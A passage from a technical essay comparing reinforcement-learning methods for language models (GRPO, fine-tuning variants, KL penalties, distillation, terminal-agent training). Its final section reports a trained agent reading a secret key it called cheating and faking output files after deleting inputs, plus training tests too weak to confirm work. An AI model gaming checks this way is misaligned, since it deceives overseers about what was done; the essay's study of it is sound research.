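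where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the average update is 0.5·∇p + 0.5·∇p = ∇p, which is the policy gradient for accuracy. The weights are simply the rewards of 1 and 0 minus a baseline of 0.5. Rewards of plus and minus one would have the same effect with steps twice as large.

Both methods also discard groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. The experiments used groups of five. If we ignore clipping and the division by length, the average update for a prompt is ∇p multiplied by these factors:

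| Chance of a correct answer, p | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 1.90 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.72 | 0.94 |

For any single prompt, the average updates from GRPO and the fine-tuning method point in the same direction. The methods differ in how much weight they give to hard prompts relative to ones of medium difficulty. It is at least as accurate to call the fine-tuning method a policy gradient as to call GRPO a kind of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers behaves differently, as the forgetting experiments showed.

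The paper's results are mostly, but not entirely, what one would expect from two such similar methods. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All scores are percentages:

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 0.07 | 55.87 | 51.71 | 55.72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 0.05 | 37.73 | 44.01 | 37.86 |
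| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 22.67 | 78.24 | 74.98 | 76.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 0.09 | 71.43 | 53.57 | 65.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 75.13 | 84.59 | 81.95 | 83.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Countdown | 0.01 | 55.96 | 56.92 | 54.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 40.80 | 34.00 | 48.60 | 49.40 |

With the smallest Qwen model, GRPO and fine-tuning on both kinds of answer are practically tied. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown. The test has about 1,000 puzzles, so the standard error of this difference is around 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. GRPO still scored 70.82% without the KL penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain the lead.

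On MATH-500, fine-tuning beat GRPO by 15.4 points, and GRPO left the model worse than it was before training. The models had trained only on GSM8K, so this tests whether the training carried over to harder problems. The order was reversed with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where GRPO scored 33.0% and fine-tuning scored 30.2%. The 15.4-point gap doesn't support the claim that the methods are interchangeable, but the tables give no spread across random seeds, so it could reflect a real difference or one unlucky run.

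A control experiment gives another reason for caution. Before any filtering, training only on correct answers, only on wrong answers or on both should produce an average update proportional to ∇p. Yet training only on wrong answers scored 55.27% and 76.04% on GSM8K with the two Qwen models and exactly 0% on Countdown with both. Methods with the same average gradient can evidently produce very different results because the noise in their updates differs.

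Filtering may contribute to the failure. A wrong answer is used only if at least one of the other four answers to the same prompt is correct. At p = 1%, the average update from wrong answers is therefore about 4% of its unfiltered size. But the smaller Qwen model also began with almost no correct answers on GSM8K and learned well there, so something about the puzzles must matter too.

The paper draws two broader conclusions that don't follow from the equivalence. One is its suggestion that reinforcement learning may only be refining abilities the base model already had. That might be true, but describing the method as filtered fine-tuning doesn't establish such a limit. Each round samples from the updated model, so answers that were very rare at the start can become common enough to learn from.

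VinePPO provides evidence against the other conclusion, that the MDP itself is degenerate. It uses the same states, deterministic transitions and final reward, and still benefits from estimating the value of partial solutions. The sequence therefore contains useful information that GRPO does not estimate.

### Why wrong answers get longer

Reasoning models often write longer answers as training proceeds, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that the models are learning to think. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute the longer answers to the way GRPO spreads the reward over the tokens. They call this "splitting" the reward, a term that conflates two separate things.

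Having a single reward at the end gives every token equal credit, which doesn't favour long or short answers. GRPO's length bias comes from dividing each response's contribution by its length.

Suppose a group contains a short and a long correct answer, and a short and a long wrong one. GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Dr. GRPO's advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and it also replaces each answer's own length with a constant, here 1,000:

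| Answer | Tokens | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

If each answer has its own adjustable logit and all four start out equally likely, GRPO lowers the logit of the short wrong answer ten times as fast as that of the long one. The remaining wrong answers are therefore mostly long. Dr. GRPO makes both wrong answers less likely at the same rate while still giving every token equal credit, so equal credit cannot be the cause of the bias.

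*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, reported that the correction made models use fewer tokens without hurting their reasoning. Samineni and colleagues cite it, but none of their runs keeps equal credit while removing the division by length, so their experiments can't separate the effect of equal credit from that of the division.

Their measurements do fit the length bias. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with GRPO, correct answers grew only slightly longer, but wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. Fine-tuning on both kinds of answer produced the same pattern, while fine-tuning on correct answers alone did not.

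Puzzle difficulty may explain part of this. As the model improves, the puzzles it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, and hard puzzles may lead to longer attempts under any training method. The run trained only on correct answers is an imperfect control because it solved fewer puzzles. Comparing the length of wrong answers to the same puzzles throughout training would be a better test.

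### Conversations with several turns

The two readings are equivalent only for a single response. Training on each turn of a conversation as a separate bandit problem can change what the model learns.

Suppose a user writes that a program is slow. The model can guess at a fix, which earns 3 points now and leads to a second turn worth 2, or ask which part is slow, which earns 1 point now and leads to a second turn worth 5. If the second-turn values already include the KL penalty, asking has the higher total over the whole conversation, 6 against 5. With β = 1 and a reference policy that guesses and asks equally often, bandit training that scores only the current turn makes the model about 7.4 times as likely to guess as to ask. Training on the whole conversation makes it about 2.7 times as likely to ask as to guess.

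Bandit training can also use unrepresentative conversations, because its prompts often contain earlier turns written by another model. If the model being trained would have asked a question at the start, it may get little training in continuing from the user's answer. Collecting new conversations with that model would fix this, but training would still not credit a turn for its later effects.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a method called REFUEL. It samples two alternative replies at some point in a conversation, lets the current model finish both conversations with a simulated user, and compares the rewards that follow. It then trains the model so that the change in one reply's log-probability, minus the change in the other's, matches the difference in future reward. In the example, that difference would favour the question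 by 1 point.

When Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, REFUEL did better than DPO and other methods that treat the earlier turns as a long prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. These results depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one, because asking a question helps only through the user's reply.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) compares entire conversations instead of single replies. In its main test, a teacher model guided a student model through a topic in a simulated lesson, and training on preferences between whole lessons beat standard RLHF baselines. In a separate environment with a known reward, the method matched reinforcement learning on that reward, although it was trained only on preferences.

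These experiments from 2024 show that later turns can matter, but they used simulated users, so they don't measure how much later turns matter to people. A teacher whose best explanation comes three turns later is an especially favourable case for showing this. For a question with a complete one-turn answer, such as who is president of South Africa, treating the turn as a bandit problem may lose nothing.

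## What published training recipes keep of the formulation

Laboratories can train a model without settling any of these questions, but they have to choose a reward, a weight for the KL penalty and a way of assigning credit. Some of them publish what they chose. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a recipe for a reasoning model, which writes out long working before its answer. *GLM-5* (2026) is the report on a large model that the Chinese company Z.ai trained for reasoning, programming, web search and chat. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, train terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The table compares these recipes with InstructGPT:

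| Recipe | Source of the reward | Unit of action | KL penalty to a reference model | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | reward model trained on human rankings | token, with a critic | yes, at each token | one response |
| *DAPO* | check of a mathematical answer, plus a penalty for excessive length | token, all with the same advantage | none | one response of up to 20,480 tokens |
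| *GLM-5*, reasoning | right-or-wrong verdict from a judge model or an automatic check | token, all with the same advantage | none | one response, with tools for some problems |
| *GLM-5*, agents | checks of the outcome, such as software tests | the model's own tokens, all with the same advantage | none in the published objective | many turns |
| Ivison and colleagues | tests, some with graded scores | the model's own tokens, all with the same advantage | none (β = 0) | up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens |

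Only InstructGPT's row has a reward model trained on human rankings, but learned rewards remain in use. After the reasoning and agent stages, the *GLM-5* team ran a general stage for qualities such as empathy and writing style. This stage combined fixed rules, ordinary reward models and language models that write an assessment. The team considers ordinary reward models easier to exploit and the written assessments noisier. The team also added answers by human experts, because optimising against model-written text alone tended to make the style verbose and formulaic.

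These reports are good evidence of what developers do, but weaker evidence of what works. Closed laboratories publish little about their training. *DAPO* criticises OpenAI and DeepSeek for leaving out key details of their reasoning models. Its first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from a base model of the same size.

Recipes also change many things at once. The *DAPO* team raised its score from 30% to 50% by adding five changes one after another, but it did not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty separately. Ivison and colleagues concede that their training data may have beaten other datasets partly because it kept training stable, and not because the tasks were harder or more varied. The recipes also influence each other. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long answers, dropped the KL term because DAPO had,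 so it adds little evidence that dropping the term helps.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because RLHF was meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way. This is a reason not to hold the policy close to its starting point, but it doesn't show that a weak penalty would do harm. The source of the reward probably matters as much. DAPO checks the final answer by rule, so there is no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, and preventing that exploitation was the best-known reason for the penalty.

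Long responses are another difficulty, because a KL penalty summed over tokens grows with length. Suppose training changes the log-probability of each token by 0.01 nats on average. A 50-token summary is then 0.5 nats from the reference, and a 20,000-token solution is 200 nats from it. At β = 0.05, which *REBEL* (2024) uses for summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty is 0.025 points for the summary and 10 points for the solution. In DAPO, the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by only 2 points. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of a response, which avoids most of this problem, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

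*GLM-5* explains more briefly that it removes the KL penalty to speed up improvement. It reports no comparison with and without the penalty. The claim is plausible, since the penalty opposes the reward whenever a better answer is unlikely under the reference model. Removing the penalty also means the laboratory no longer has to store and run a frozen copy of the model.

Ivison and colleagues tried training with and without a KL penalty. The average reward in their runs often fell sharply after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made these drops less severe, but the reward was lower overall than in runs without it. The first version of their paper mentions this in one sentence, without the value of β or any figures, so we can't tell how much the penalty reduced the reward or whether a smaller β would have been a better compromise.

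The lower reward under the penalty is expected, because the optimum of a penalised objective never earns more reward than the optimum of the unpenalised one. The penalty's effect on collapse is more interesting, because the collapse was a different problem from overoptimisation. The training reward fell, so the policy was not simply getting better at exploiting it. Ivison and colleagues attribute the collapse to numerical mismatches between their training and text-generation software, the large number of turns and overloaded machines.

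### Limits around the sampling policy

Laboratories use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, because they round numbers differently. Agent training adds a delay because some runs take much longer than others. The generating machines keep using old weights while the training machines update the model, so a single long run may contain text from several versions of the model.

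Small mismatches can have large effects. GLM-5 looks up the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. When the lookup used fast programs that could return different results for the same input, training deteriorated badly within a few steps. A slower program that always gives the same result solved the problem. Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch in their training by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision.

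Recipes deal with the remaining mismatch by ignoring the tokens most affected. The reasoning stage of *GLM-5* uses a method called IcePop, which compares the two programs' probabilities for each token at the weights that generated it:

ρₜ = π_train(yₜ ∣ sₜ) / π_infer(yₜ ∣ sₜ)

IcePop multiplies the token's update by ρₜ if ρₜ is between 1/2 and 2, and sets the update to zero otherwise. The report calls the upper limit of 2 β, but this β is not the weight of a KL penalty.

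To train agents, *GLM-5* divides each token's current probability by the one recorded when it was generated, and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside set limits. This is stricter than PPO's clipping. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.28, and a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.7 times its earlier probability. PPO would still raise the token's probability, because that moves the policy back towards the one that generated the sample, but *GLM-5* ignores the token. It also discards an agent's whole run if any part of it came from weights that are too old.

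Ivison and colleagues use divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which limits the difference between two probabilities instead of their ratio. It treats each choice as being between the sampled token and everything else, so that the total variation distance is simply

| π_train(yₜ ∣ sₜ) − π_infer(yₜ ∣ sₜ) |

and their limit is 0.1. A token that goes from 1% to 2% has doubled, which is outside DAPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28, but its probability has changed by only 0.01. A token that falls from 90% to 75% has a ratio of 0.83, inside DAPO's range, but the change of 0.15 exceeds the DPPO limit.

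*DAPO* had already described the same weakness in ratios. With PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its update stops, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* raised the limit to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens could gain more, and reported that responses stayed more varied.

### Why this is a different constraint

A KL penalty to a reference model limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. The newer limits, such as DAPO's, compare the current policy with the one that generated the latest samples, which training keeps replacing. They therefore limit each update but not the total distance. If a token's probability starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.28 each round, it passes 50% after 16 rounds without any round exceeding DAPO's limit.

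An idealised version shows what happens to the closed-form optimum. Suppose that in each round we maximise the expected reward minus β′ times the KL divergence from the latest policy π_k. The formula for the optimum then gives

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp( r(y)/β′ )

and after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β′ )

The policy after k rounds is the same as the optimum for a fixed penalty to the starting model with β = β′/k. In the toy problem with β′ = 5, response C has a probability of 16% after one round, 59% after five and 94% after ten. After 50 rounds, the policy almost always gives C. No fixed β describes the policy that this training approaches, because the effective penalty keeps shrinking. Real training matches this only approximately, since clipping is not a KL penalty and the gradients are noisy.

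*Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, derives the closed-form optimum for whole runs, but notes that this formula does not describe the paper's own objective, which is clipped PPO with no KL penalty. The formula can still be useful for analysing a KL-regularised problem.

Without a fixed penalty, training has to be limited in some other way. Ivison and colleagues normally train for 500 steps, test the model on a terminal benchmark every 100 steps, and keep the version that scores best. Selecting by benchmark score partly replaces β, which limits how far training moves the model from its reference policy in RLHF.

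### Where KL terms remain

Preference tuning still uses KL coefficients. In DPO the coefficient β is part of the loss, and setting it to zero would make the loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. *REBEL* used a coefficient of 0.05 for PPO, RLOO and DPO when training on people's preferences between summaries.

Recent recipes also use KL divergences to combine several specialised models. *GLM-5* reports that training for one goal after another could erode skills learned earlier, so the model's final training stage uses on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each of the student's tokens. The teachers are the versions of the model saved at the end of earlier stages. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the other large models trained with such a stage.

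*Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to a third party's research notes on the report, the company trained nine experts with reinforcement learning, for different combinations of subject and reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead produces its largest model by merging the weights of separate experts and then applying supervised fine-tuning.

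*MOPD* (2026) sets out distillation from several teachers in detail. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject, and the loss is the reverse KL divergence from the student to that teacher, averaged over the tokens the student wrote. In the policy-gradient version, the advantage of a token is

Âₜ = log( π_teacher(yₜ ∣ sₜ) / π(yₜ ∣ sₜ) )

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is 1.10. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%, the advantage is −2.30. Every token gets its own feedback, so the student doesn't have to write several responses to the same prompt for comparison. *GLM-5* therefore reduces the group size from 32 to 1 for this stage. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) uses the same log-ratio for agents and mixes prompts for different tasks and teachers in each batch.

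Like the token-level KL losses, this formula ignores a token's effect on later divergence. This matters less here, because a student that matches its teacher at every token has zero divergence under either calculation. Comparing the teacher's full vocabulary would take a lot of compute, so *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) compares only the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probabilities. It applies a correction because those probabilities don't sum to 1.

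In distillation, the KL divergence is the whole objective and is measured against a trained teacher, whereas in RLHF it is a penalty on the reward and is measured against the starting model. If the teacher were π*, distilling it would maximise the KL-regularised objective. But GLM-5's reasoning teacher was trained without a reference penalty, so its training did not target that optimum.

The form of the divergence may not matter much. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the log-ratio with +1 when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student, and −1 when it gives a lower one. The results were as good or better. On average, this rule reduces the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, so it still moves the student towards the teacher.

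### The problem an agent has to solve

Terminal agents depart from the bandit formulation in a more basic way. The agent writes a command, the computer runs it, and the output becomes part of the text the agent reads next. Much of the transcript therefore comes from the computer, and the effects of earlier commands determine what the agent can do later.

To write this down, let zₜ be the true state of the computer, including its files and running programs, and let hₜ be the text in front of the model. The text starts as the task, h₁ = x. In each turn:

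aₜ ∼ π(· ∣ hₜ)  (the model writes its reasoning and a command)

zₜ₊₁ ∼ P(· ∣ zₜ, aₜ)  (the command changes the computer)

oₜ ∼ O(· ∣ zₜ₊₁, aₜ)  (the computer returns some output)

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

After T turns, a checker examines the result, and the objective is

J(π) = E[ R(x, h_{T+1}, z_{T+1}) ] − β · E[ Σₜ log( π(aₜ ∣ hₜ) / π_ref(aₜ ∣ hₜ) ) ]

This is a partially observable MDP, because the model sees the output but not the full state of the computer. A list of file names, for example, doesn't show what is in the files. The agent recipes in the table set β to 0 or leave the penalty out. With a baseline b, the policy gradient is then

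∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ ∣ hₜ) ]

*GLM-5* uses the average reward of several attempts at the same task as the baseline and excludes the environment's text from the loss. Every token the model generates in an attempt gets the same credit, as in a bandit. Agents trained this way face a sequential problem, but developers still train them with one score for the whole attempt.

The closed-form optimum does not carry over as easily. Suppose an agent can read a reliable file for a reward of 2, or run a web search that yields 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each equally often, and β = 1. Applying the formula for π* to whole transcripts gives the search a probability of 59% and makes 95% of searches succeed, but the policy cannot change the search's 50% success rate. The optimal policy has to use the search's average reward of 1.5, so it searches 38% of the time.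 The token-level formulas from DPO's extension to MDPs work here if one averages the next state's value over the environment's possible replies.

### Long runs and hidden information

Ivison and colleagues found that terminal tasks often took more than 20 steps. Training became less stable after about 10 turns, but not in early experiments with fewer than five. This suggests the number of turns matters, but longer runs also contain more tokens and leave more time for the model's weights to change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turn count.

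The state in the token-level MDP is supposed to contain everything written so far, but the model's context sometimes omits part of it. When GLM-5 searches the web, its developers keep the five latest tool results and replace older ones with a short note saying that the result was omitted. This raised its score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, from 55.3% to 62.0%. In a further variant, the software deletes the entire tool history once the text exceeds 32,000 tokens.

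The same actions can also lead to different rewards, which a fixed reward r(x, y) for each prompt and response cannot represent. Ivison and colleagues ran their simulated computers on the same machines as the model, and heavy load sometimes slowed commands during training. *GLM-5* records why each attempt failed and excludes those where the simulated computer crashed. If more than half of a group's attempts are still valid, it repeats some of them to fill the group; otherwise it drops the group.

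### When the agent can change what the checker sees

A chatbot in ordinary RLHF can influence its score only through the text of its answer, whereas an agent can alter the files that the checker will read. Ivison and colleagues looked for this in their trained 9-billion-parameter model and found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. In its reasoning, it described this as cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand.

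Both attempts scored 0 on the benchmark, so they did not inflate the results. The review was brief and did not cover the model before training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made such behaviour more common.

The checks used for training were less reliable. For a later version of the dataset, the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the original 14,601 tasks. The review flagged 76% for having tests too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the task, and another 11% for including the answer or the tests among the starting files. Only 8% had no flagged problems. The team used the same model to repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped 1,036 others.

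These are one model's judgements, and the team did not have it recheck the repaired tasks. But the June version of the paper, which used the original tasks, reported an improvement from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate benchmark with its own tests. Weak checks evidently did not stop the model from learning useful skills. It is harder to tell from a benchmark score how much they also taught it to satisfy the tests without doing the work, because a failed attempt to cheat counts the same as an honest failure.
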